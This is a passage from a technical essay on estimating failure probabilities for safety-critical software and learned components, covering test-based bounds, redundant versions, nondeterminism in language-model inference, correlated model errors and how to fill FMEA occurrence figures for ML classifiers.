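Daniels and Tudor consider the whole approach flawed because most programs break the first two conditions. In one of their examples, a program with a 16-bit counter much like the compressor's works 65,535 times in a row and then fails. Another program cannot handle 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on the next leap day. They also doubt that a million copies running for one hour each provide the same evidence as one copy running for a million hours, because the short runs can't reveal a fault that appears only in the second hour.

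Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples misapply the mathematics. An analyst must first define a trial, with a fixed starting state and an outcome of success or failure, and then show that one trial doesn't affect the next. A reactor shutdown device can meet this requirement if it sets all its memory to zero after each use, but a program with a counter that carries over from one run to the next does not. In the leap-day example, the date is one of the program's inputs, and a record of runs on other dates doesn't usually justify any confidence about a new one.

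Some memory is harmless. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a program that stores recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise. If the program starts afresh each time, an analyst can treat the whole sequence of temperatures as a single input.

Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but limiting the bound to programs with a clean start concedes much of what Daniels and Tudor wanted to show. The compressor program keeps its hour count through a restart, so a tester could simulate any number of pressure drops on new machines and never see a failure. The tester could fix this by treating the count as an input and drawing it at random from the ages of the customer's machines. But testers would do this only if they already suspected that the count matters, and by then they would be close to finding the bug.

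### Debugging records and separately written versions

Besides the results of the final test, developers have evidence from how often earlier versions failed. To use it, they can fit a *reliability growth model*, which is a curve fitted to the history of failures and corrections, and extrapolate it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs per second, and may have at most one chance in 10⁹ of failing in ten hours, needs a failure probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last necessary one would take between 45,000 and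 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program, even if the model were exactly right.

Littlewood explains the slow progress by differences in how often bugs cause failures. A bug that causes frequent failures tends to appear early, and removing it helps a lot. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, while the class that caused failures most often did so about once in 19 months. Even when the target is modest, extrapolating the curve also requires assuming that the latest correction was as good as the earlier ones, and for a safety system somebody has to show that it didn't introduce a new fault.

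Littlewood and Strigini examined the limits of testing in another 1993 paper. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no reason beforehand to prefer one failure rate to another. If that means treating all rates as equally likely, the probability that the system survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This gives a system an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For a 99 percent chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours without failure, it must already have run for 99,000 hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if developers achieved the reliability that aircraft need, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

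Another way to claim a very low failure probability is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which vote on each answer, and to assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about 3×10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ over an hour at one execution per second. Without assuming independence, the probability for the hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

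Testing also cannot establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, so the testers could not tell which rate was right.

Experiments on less reliable programs suggest that different versions of a program don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson commissioned 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer. Littlewood accepts that several versions are usually better than one, but sees no convincing way to measure the improvement in a particular system.

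### Confidence that the software has no faults

Confidence that a program has no bugs is not a failure rate, but it can help an analyst calculate one. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, let q be the probability that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, and f the probability that it fails on a demand if it does have them. The probability of surviving n demands is then

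q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose assessors are 99 percent sure that an aircraft's software is free of catastrophic faults, and that faulty software would fail once in a million flights. Over 100 million flights, the probability of no failure is still 99 percent. If the software were certain to be faulty, that probability would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero.

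Passengers also need some protection in case the assessors are wrong. Test flights provide it, but there might be only about 1,000 before certification. Rushby and colleagues suggest building confidence in stages. The test flights need only support the first six months with a small fleet, and the record from those six months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. They offer this to explain why certification works in aviation, where developers follow a demanding process and nobody calculates a software failure rate.

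The argument depends on a believable value for q. The paper proposes asking certifiers how many out of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, or counting systems that have never failed. It acknowledges that both approaches have weaknesses. Experience offers some support. Daniels and Tudor write that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under the aviation guidance failed to do what its requirements specified. But they also describe crashes in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were unsafe, as with the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. A value of q that covers only coding errors would leave those accidents out.

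Littlewood applies the same idea to a nuclear plant with two protection systems. At Sizewell B, the main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood pessimistically assumes that an imperfect backup always fails when the main system does. If the backup's imperfection is independent of the main system's failures, both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating this by direct testing at 95 percent confidence would take three million demands. Independence is more plausible here than for two versions that both have bugs, since it doesn't require the two systems to fail on different inputs. But someone still has to justify the one-in-100 figure, preferably with a mathematical proof that the backup is correct,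 and proofs can contain mistakes.

### Records from earlier use

Suppliers of existing software often argue that it is *proven in use*, meaning that its record in other applications shows it to be safe. Daniels and Tudor report strong lobbying to let safety-critical systems use software that was not developed to any safety standard, provided it has enough service history. In 2021 a committee at the organization that publishes the US aviation guidance was working on this for commercial and open-source software.

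Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a relevant failure. That is more than three times the 3×10⁷ hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95 percent confidence. But an operating system carries information forward from the moment it starts, so a single trial runs from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrived in that time, including when it arrived. Such a history almost never repeats. For the logs to apply, the new application would need the same distribution of histories as the old ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that. Even a restart may not erase all earlier information, because the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared as a source of random numbers.

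Applied this strictly, the rule would also disqualify resistor data, since no two pieces of equipment have identical temperatures and voltages. But a small mismatch, such as a slightly warmer cabinet, usually raises a resistor's failure rate only slightly, while a single unfamiliar input can cause daily failures in a program that had never failed before.

Failure records often lack the data needed to calculate a probability per demand. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 reports that US plants had filed with the regulator from 2016 to 2023. They found 43 events involving digital systems, 20 of them related to software. The databases did not consistently give the number of demands or hours of operation, so the researchers could not calculate a failure probability per demand or a failure rate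 per hour. In a larger industry database, 61 percent of the software-related events had no known cause.

### Estimating from the quality of development

Some analysts need a failure probability for software that they can't test. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* that following the cautious rule of assuming such software always fails may underestimate how much safety a nuclear plant gains from digital equipment. Their laboratory, Idaho National Laboratory, has developed a method for these cases called BAHAMAS, which is based on the assumption that software failures come from human errors during development. It estimates the probability of those errors with techniques that engineers already use for plant operators' mistakes.

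Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, demonstrate it on a processor that should signal a reactor to shut down. The calculation has four steps:

1. They choose a starting distribution for comparable safety software, with its peak at 10⁻⁴ per demand, and update it with a record of 4,457 demands and no failures. The resulting mean is 2.04×10⁻⁴.
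2. They use human error rates to estimate the probability that developers of such software leave a fault in it, and get 0.01285.
3. They divide the first number by the second, which gives 0.0159 as the probability that faulty software fails on a demand.
4. They estimate the probability of a fault in the particular processor, 0.01179, and multiply it by 0.0159. The answer is 1.87×10⁻⁴.

The analysis of human error lowers the result by only about 8 percent, from 2.04×10⁻⁴ to 1.87×10⁻⁴. Almost all the rest of the result comes from the starting distribution and the record of other systems. The method therefore depends on the assumption that comparing the quality of a program's development with that of similar programs can predict its reliability. Shorthill and colleagues say this assumption still needs validation. They also place their result in SIL 4, although 1.87×10⁻⁴ is in the SIL 3 band.

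The paper also assumes that 5 percent of the failure probability comes from all the plant's identical redundant processors failing together, which puts the probability of losing them all at 9.4×10⁻⁶. The 5 percent figure comes from general experience with well-engineered safety systems, but it seems much too low for software, because identical copies have the same bugs and these processors monitor the same reactor. If the share were close to 100 percent, that probability would be almost 20 times higher.

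*A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems* (Wang, Shorthill and colleagues, 2026) presents a web application that includes BAHAMAS. The method can give designers a rough estimate of failure probability while they are still comparing designs. It can't replace the missing tests, since two teams with equally careful procedures may still produce programs of very different reliability.

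### What an analyst can enter in the table

These methods give an analyst a failure probability for a function of the whole program. For the compressor, the FMEA row might be "no stop command at low pressure". After 3,000 simulated pressure drops without a failure, the analyst could enter "below 10⁻³ per demand, 95 percent confidence", together with the customer's profile and the version of the program. The military handbook allows a figure below 1 if an analysis justifies it, and these tests provide one.

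The same tests provide no figure for the row "stop command when the pressure is fine", a point Ladkin makes about the reactor shutdown device. A false signal can come at any moment, so testers have to count hours of normal operation instead of demands. The analyst also can't multiply the figures for two functions of one program in a fault tree without evidence that the functions fail independently.

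The original objection still mostly holds for individual bugs. An undiscovered bug has a probability under every profile, but it can't be given a row in the table because nobody knows what to write under "failure mode and causes". The probability for a known bug, such as the error in the hour count, is easy to calculate, but it is mainly useful for deciding whether the rental firm should stop its older compressors until the correction arrives.

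## What is random and what is fixed in a learned component's failures

Like the compressor program, a learned component receives its inputs at random, and its failure rate depends on the operational profile. It can also give different answers to the same input, because developers often have a language model pick its words at random and because the arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. A second training run on the same data would also have produced a different model.

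Let p(x) be the probability that the component fails on input x. For the compressor program, p(x) is always 0 or 1, but for a learned component it can also lie in between. How p(x) varies across inputs determines how much a second attempt or a backup model helps.

### Sampling

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the software around it then picks token i with probability

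e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose an operator shows a language model the log of a damaged compressor and asks whether to start the machine. The model almost always answers "no" or "yes", and at T = 1 it gives the right answer, "no", 99 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 it is wrong about once in 10,000 times. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so in this example the model always answers "no".

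On another log, the wrong answer may have the higher score, and lowering the temperature then makes the model wrong more often. A lower temperature pushes p(x) toward 0 on some inputs and toward 1 on others, so the overall failure rate can rise or fall.

At temperature zero the output should be the same every time, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it, but in practice it can vary.

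### Numerical differences between identical runs

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a different output is not necessarily a failure.

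The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was identical every time. This is evidence against the common assumption that the order varies because the chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times.

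The company traced the problem to the load on the server. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order in which it adds numbers to suit the batch size, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. When the researchers forced the software to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, does not solve this problem. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the output of image generators depends on the batch even with a fixed seed.

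Rounding changes which token a model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small model made when processing texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top choice changed 62 times, always where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, so the paper describes the effect as a small set of arithmetic paths, not noise. In a related test, batch size made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, so a tester who used only that length would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

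*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens changed with batch size in five other models. A single changed token can affect every token after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers to 350 requests run one at a time and again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

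These differences can also change how many answers a model gets right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition was 9 percentage points (fewer than three answers) with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation with the 16-bit format was about one point.

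Server operators can remove the batch effect, but doing so can slow the server. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, the whole server slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. More recently, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that gives repeatable results with "minimal performance overhead". Where the effect remains, it resembles a race condition in an ordinary program. An engineer could count the batch size as part of the input x, but the user can neither see nor control it.

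### The training run

Training usually starts with random values for the model's weights, the numbers it adjusts, and goes through the data in random order. A different random seed therefore gives a different model, which may have the same overall error rate but fail on other inputs. Even the same seed may not reproduce a model exactly, because the cores of a graphics chip sometimes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the order can change how the total is rounded. Thinking Machines found that this explanation applies to one common step of training, but not to a finished model answering requests.

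Differences between models trained with different random seeds resemble the variation between resistors from one factory. But developers usually train one model and copy it, whereas a factory makes each resistor separately, with its own small flaws. Testing many copies of a model therefore doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

If the weights, the sampling and the order of additions are all fixed, p(x) is again either 0 or 1. The model then fails on the same inputs every time, just as the compressor program does.

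### Two differences from a bug

Even so, a repeatable error in a model is not quite the same as a bug, because even a correctly built model is expected to make some errors. Suppose an image classifier reads the compressor's oil gauge through a camera. When the glass steams up, a gauge at zero and a gauge at normal pressure can produce the same picture. If one such picture in ten shows a gauge at zero, a classifier that makes as few errors as possible will output "normal" for all of them and be wrong 10 percent of the time. Better training on the same pictures can't lower that error rate.

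The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several reasons why learned perception "will never be perfect", including ambiguous images, gaps and labeling errors in the training data, and the tendency of training to reduce mistakes in common situations by allowing more in rare ones. Some of a model's errors, however, resemble bugs. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. That mistake had a clear trigger, and developers could correct it with better data.

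Learned components weaken the argument that a known fault needs no failure rate because someone will fix it. Developers routinely release a classifier knowing that it got 1 percent of the test images wrong. They often can't correct those errors one by one, and retraining the model may create new ones.

The other difference is that a learned component often has no full specification. An engineer can't say which inputs belong to F, the set that the component gets wrong, without knowing the right answer for each. A one-line rule gives the pressure at which the compressor program must stop the motor, but nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels show a gauge at zero. The National Academies say that the data specify what the component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. For inputs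 between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs should get similar answers.

The gauge has a true reading to compare with. But if a language model summarizes a maintenance log and leaves out a minor leak, two competent engineers may disagree about whether the model failed. The value of p(x) then depends on which engineer scores the summary.

### When a second attempt fails too

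The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the operational profile, written E[p(x)]. Suppose the software makes k attempts at the same input, with fresh random draws each time. For a given x the attempts are independent, so they all fail with probability p(x)^k. Averaged over the inputs, the probability that all k attempts fail is

E[p(x)^k]

The table below applies this to three invented models, each with an overall failure rate of 1 percent. In the third model, half the failures come from inputs that always fail, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining inputs.

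| Attempts | 1% of inputs always fail | Every input fails 1% of the time | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.503% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.500% |

For two attempts, the formula is equivalent to

E[p(x)²] = (E[p(x)])² + Var(p(x))

The first term is the square of the failure rate, which an engineer would calculate for two independent pressure sensors. That calculation leaves out the variance, which is zero only if practically every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

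Testers can't distinguish the three models with an ordinary accuracy test, because it runs each input only once, but they can by rerunning the failed cases. The share that fail again estimates E[p(x)²] / E[p(x)], which is 100 percent for the first model, 1 percent for the second and about 50 percent for the third.

A second attempt is also useless unless something detects that the first one failed. A majority vote works without that detection, but it can raise the error rate on difficult inputs. If a model is wrong 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three attempts is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

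Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently AI agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. Each task scores (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs, and the agent's consistency C is the average over all tasks. An agent that always fails the same tasks gets a perfect 1, so a high score is no proof of quality. But combined with the failure rate, it gives the probability that two attempts both fail:

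E[p(x)²] = E[p(x)] − (1 − C)/4

For example, an agent with a failure rate of 30 percent and a consistency of 0.6 would fail twice in a row on 20 percent of tasks, compared with 9 percent if every task were equally hard. The formula needs many runs per task, because an agent looks more consistent than it is when there are only a few. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability, which in their definition includes consistency, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

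As the number of attempts grows, the inputs that nearly always fail account for most of the remaining failures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by a family of older language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially, as p(x)^k predicts. The average across problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because the models had almost no chance of solving a few of them. If the chance of success were one half on every problem, seven attempts would bring the average failure rate below 1 percent. If the chance were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), and reaching 1 percent would take 99 attempts.

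### Separately trained models

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this result for separately written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If a customer picks two programmers at random, both programs fail with probability E[θ(x)²]. The programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input, which is implausible because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee explain that hardware designers had not needed to worry about this because they assumed that parts share no design faults and degrade independently.

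The same calculation can be done with training seeds instead of programmers. If θ(x) is the share of training runs whose model fails on input x, two models trained with different seeds both fail on a random input with probability E[θ(x)²].

Programs written by deliberately different methods may fail together less often. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the calculation to a pair of programs, one written by method A and the other by method B. The probability that both fail on the same input is E[θ_A(x)θ_B(x)]. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, this probability is lower than if the programs failed independently.

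Current language models seem to fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to find a backup that is both accurate and independent.

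Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for this and for each model's error rate in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. It scores shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore remove about half of the shared errors beyond chance, although the study shows only a correlation.

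Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed a first screening and were then run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

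Voting still helped on average. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and voting groups of three failed on an average of 131. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, more than the average for single programs. A customer who picked three programs might not know which kind of group they had.

Using the same model twice is riskier still. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply their reliabilities.

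### Comparison with the hardware assumptions

A resistor's failure rate is meaningful because separately made parts fail at random, independently and at a stable rate. Each source of variation in a learned component meets only some of these conditions.

| Source of variation | What it shares with hardware | Where it breaks the hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs met in use | Failures come unpredictably, at a stable rate while the profile is stable | Copies that receive the same input fail together |
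| Sampling | Repeated attempts at one input are independent | The chance of failure differs between inputs, so failures still cluster |
| Numerical differences | Changes look random to the user | They depend on server load and chip type, so a rate from one server may not apply to another |
| Training run | Each run gives a slightly different product | Developers normally copy a single product, so there is no record of many separately made ones |

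The table doesn't establish that two components fail independently on the same input. An analyst who includes a retry or a backup model in a fault tree therefore has to measure how often both attempts fail instead of squaring the error rate.

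## The view that a measured error rate can fill the occurrence column

Testers of safety-critical software usually have no failures to count, so they can only put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Learned components usually fail often enough in tests for engineers to estimate an error rate. If an image classifier gets 1 percent of pictures wrong, a test on 10,000 pictures produces about 100 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Some engineers conclude that learned components suit the occurrence column better than ordinary programs do, because the number comes from counting failures, as it does for resistors.

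The mathematics supports this view up to a point. Machine learning researchers call a model's expected error rate on new inputs its *generalization error*. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this equals the probability of failure on demand if the inputs follow the operational profile and every wrong answer counts as one failure. A test only estimates this rate, so *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) adds a statistical margin to the measured error before using it in a hazard analysis.

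### Spending part of the failure budget on the model

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the rail company Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland made an early case for this view. They argue that machine learning models are statistical models, much like a straight line fitted to points. Such a model makes errors at some rate even if its developers do everything right. Safety standards allow a system a certain rate of dangerous random failures. Normally the whole allowance goes to hardware, because engineers are supposed to deal with software errors through careful development. Braband and Schäbe would assign part of it to the model's errors.

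In their example, a system sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the system calls an object "right" if its measurement is above a threshold z. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A system at SIL 1, the least strict safety integrity level, may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this, 0.05, to the hardware and the other half to the algorithm. But the system has to learn m and σ from a sample, so nobody knows them exactly. They therefore calculate α from pessimistic values at the edge of a confidence interval for each, and add a probability γ for each interval that the true value lies outside it:

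α + 2γ = 0.05

One possible split is α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

For α = 0.025, the threshold is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. At SIL 4 the whole budget is 10⁻⁴, so the same proportions would give α = 2.5×10⁻⁵ and a threshold about 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. A training sample of ordinary size has almost no points that far out, so the result depends on assuming a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it takes the true model as given.

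The sum also combines two different kinds of probability. α is a share of demands, whereas γ is the chance that the training sample, which the developers draw only once, was misleading. The two can legitimately be added for a single demand, but they behave differently over the life of a fleet. An α of 0.025 means about 25 dangerous errors in every 1,000 left objects, while a misleading sample would give every copy of the system too high an error rate from its first day.

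Braband and Schäbe caution that developers must weight errors by importance rather than just count them, and that this is hard when the data have many dimensions. They add that the training data must represent the conditions of use. To show how a summary figure can mislead, they reproduce four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual statistics for all four agree to at least two decimal places, but a straight line is a suitable model for only one of them.

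They end by challenging other researchers to produce a safety argument that meets an accepted standard, given a set of points in two dimensions, each labeled with one of two classes, and no knowledge of the process that generated them. If nobody can, they write, at least some types of algorithm can't be used for safety. Until someone succeeds, they see two ways for developers to avoid the problem, which are to use the model only where its errors hurt nobody or to add a simple conventional system that checks its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones.

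### Objections from the safety standards

IEC 61508 generally treats software faults as systematic. According to the survey *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), this would make all of a medical model's faults systematic too, although the standard isn't explicit about machine learning. The survey compares biased data sets and fragile models to ordinary bugs. On this reading, the allowance for random failures doesn't cover a learned component's faults.

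*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) goes further, arguing that current standards forbid developers from building something with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements. Braband and Schäbe discuss a related rule in IEC 61508, which advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above. They point out that the rule applies only to AI that corrects faults in a control system. They think assessors can accept AI that performs the system's normal function if its behavior is statistically predictable.

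A newer version of the argument accepts that the errors are systematic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reasons as Littlewood does for ordinary programs. Pai takes a neural network that always gives the same output for the same image and puts the probability of a wrong output into a fault tree beside the hardware failures. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, calls this a departure from conventional practice, which keeps software errors out of such calculations. Pai expects aviation regulators to require numerical safety targets for learned components, even though they set none for ordinary software.

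Pai's reasoning answers the survey's objection, because a systematic fault can still cause failures at a measurable rate. The objection in *Safety design concepts* is about what the standards permit, so only the committees that write them can remove it.

### Deciding what each row stands for

The analyst has to decide which failures belong in which row before anyone can count them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, finds that learned components have some unusual faults, such as a flawed training set or a badly chosen network structure, but argues that these can all cause only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. If the table had a single row for incorrect outputs, the analyst couldn't score its severity properly, because a car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 20 will annoy the drivers behind it, while one that reads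 the sign as 80 may kill someone.

In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) get more rows for the FMEA table by starting from what the component is supposed to do. The FMEA handbook of the US and German car industries lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean and colleagues add an eighth, "early function". They also separate categorical outputs from continuous ones, because some failure modes apply to only one kind.

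Their example is a cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic signs. The learned component reports the speed limit, which is a category, and the distance to where it begins, which is a continuous quantity. Overestimating the distance is an excessive function. The component can't "exceed" a category, so a wrong speed limit goes under partial function. The table below uses their failure modes, but its examples and last column are invented.

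| Failure mode | Example | Divide the number of failures by |
|---|---|---|
| No function | The car passes a sign and the component reports nothing | Signs passed |
| Partial function | The component reports 80 for a 30 sign | Signs passed |
| Exceeding function | The limit is right, but the distance is 100 meters too long | Signs read correctly |
| Delayed function | The right limit arrives after the car has passed the sign | Signs read correctly |
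| Unintended function | The component reports a limit where there is no sign | Hours driven with no sign in view |

A developer who reports only that the component reads 99 percent of signs correctly has not given the occurrence figure for any of these rows. Campean and colleagues give no occurrence figures either, because their method is for the early design stage, when there may be nothing to test.

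Hospitals already have an occurrence scale that can convert a measured error rate into a rank. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, take it from a report on radiation therapy by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Occurrence ranks run from 1, for failures in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, to 10, for failures in more than 5 percent. Detection ranks also correspond to probabilities, with the chance that a failure goes unnoticed ranging from less than 0.01 percent to more than 20 percent.

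Their example is a model that processes a medical scan, for instance to find tumors, before a physician interprets the result. They rank a faulty prediction by a model that is not robust at 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 240, the highest in their table. These ranks are only illustrations based on judgment. Mercolli and colleagues warn that such scores can vary widely and would prefer to use data, but they say robust data are often not available.

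Their table suggests why data would help. The row for a physician misinterpreting the scan because the model's output was faulty has an occurrence rank of 6, but no cause of faulty output in the previous step has a rank above 4. Physicians can't be misled by faulty outputs more often than the model produces them, so the two sets of ranks are hard to reconcile. If the hospital ran the model on a few thousand of its own scans and compared the results with expert readings, it could base both sets of ranks on the same count.

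Even then, the count would apply only to scans like those in the test. Mercolli and colleagues trained a model to outline livers, and it did well on new scans. When they altered a scan with small, carefully calculated changes that a person would hardly notice, the outline became much worse. They don't expect ordinary variation between scans to do as much damage, but they recommend using altered scans like these as a stress test.

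### A missed pedestrian at night

Suppose the makers of an automated car want to fill in the row "classifier misses a pedestrian at night". They define an encounter as a pedestrian in the car's path after dark, and a miss as an encounter in which the classifier doesn't report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. In 6,000 independent encounters, the classifier misses three pedestrians. The numbers in this example are invented.

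The estimated probability of a miss is 3/6,000, or 5×10⁻⁴ per encounter. With so few misses, the testers should also state an upper bound. For 95 percent confidence, they look for the probability at which three or fewer misses would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. If m is the expected number of misses in 6,000 encounters, then

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.05

The solution is m ≈ 7.75, and dividing by 6,000 gives about 1.3×10⁻³. (With no misses, only the first term in the brackets would remain, and m would be 3.0, as in the bound for failure-free tests.) The analyst can enter "5×10⁻⁴ per night encounter, below 1.3×10⁻³ with 95 percent confidence", along with the classifier version and the test conditions.

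Developers often count video frames instead of encounters. Suppose each of the 6,000 encounters lasts three seconds and the camera takes 30 frames per second, for a total of 540,000 frames. In the encounters that end well, the classifier overlooks the pedestrian in an average of nine frames out of 90, and in the three misses it overlooks the pedestrian in all 90. The total is 54,243 frames, or 10 percent. Someone else might divide the three missed pedestrians by the number of frames and get 5.6×10⁻⁶. On the hospital scale, the first rate would have an occurrence rank of 10 and the second a rank of 1, although both come from the same test.

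Counting frames can also make a result look more certain than it is, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. Suppose the testers count as errors only the 270 frames from the three missed encounters. The estimate is again 5×10⁻⁴, but a formula for independent trials now gives an upper bound of 5.5×10⁻⁴ instead of 1.3×10⁻³, even though the testers have learned nothing more about the classifier. Encounters can have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the testers collected all 6,000 on ten nights in one town, many would share the same weather, streets and lighting, and the formula would understate the uncertainty.

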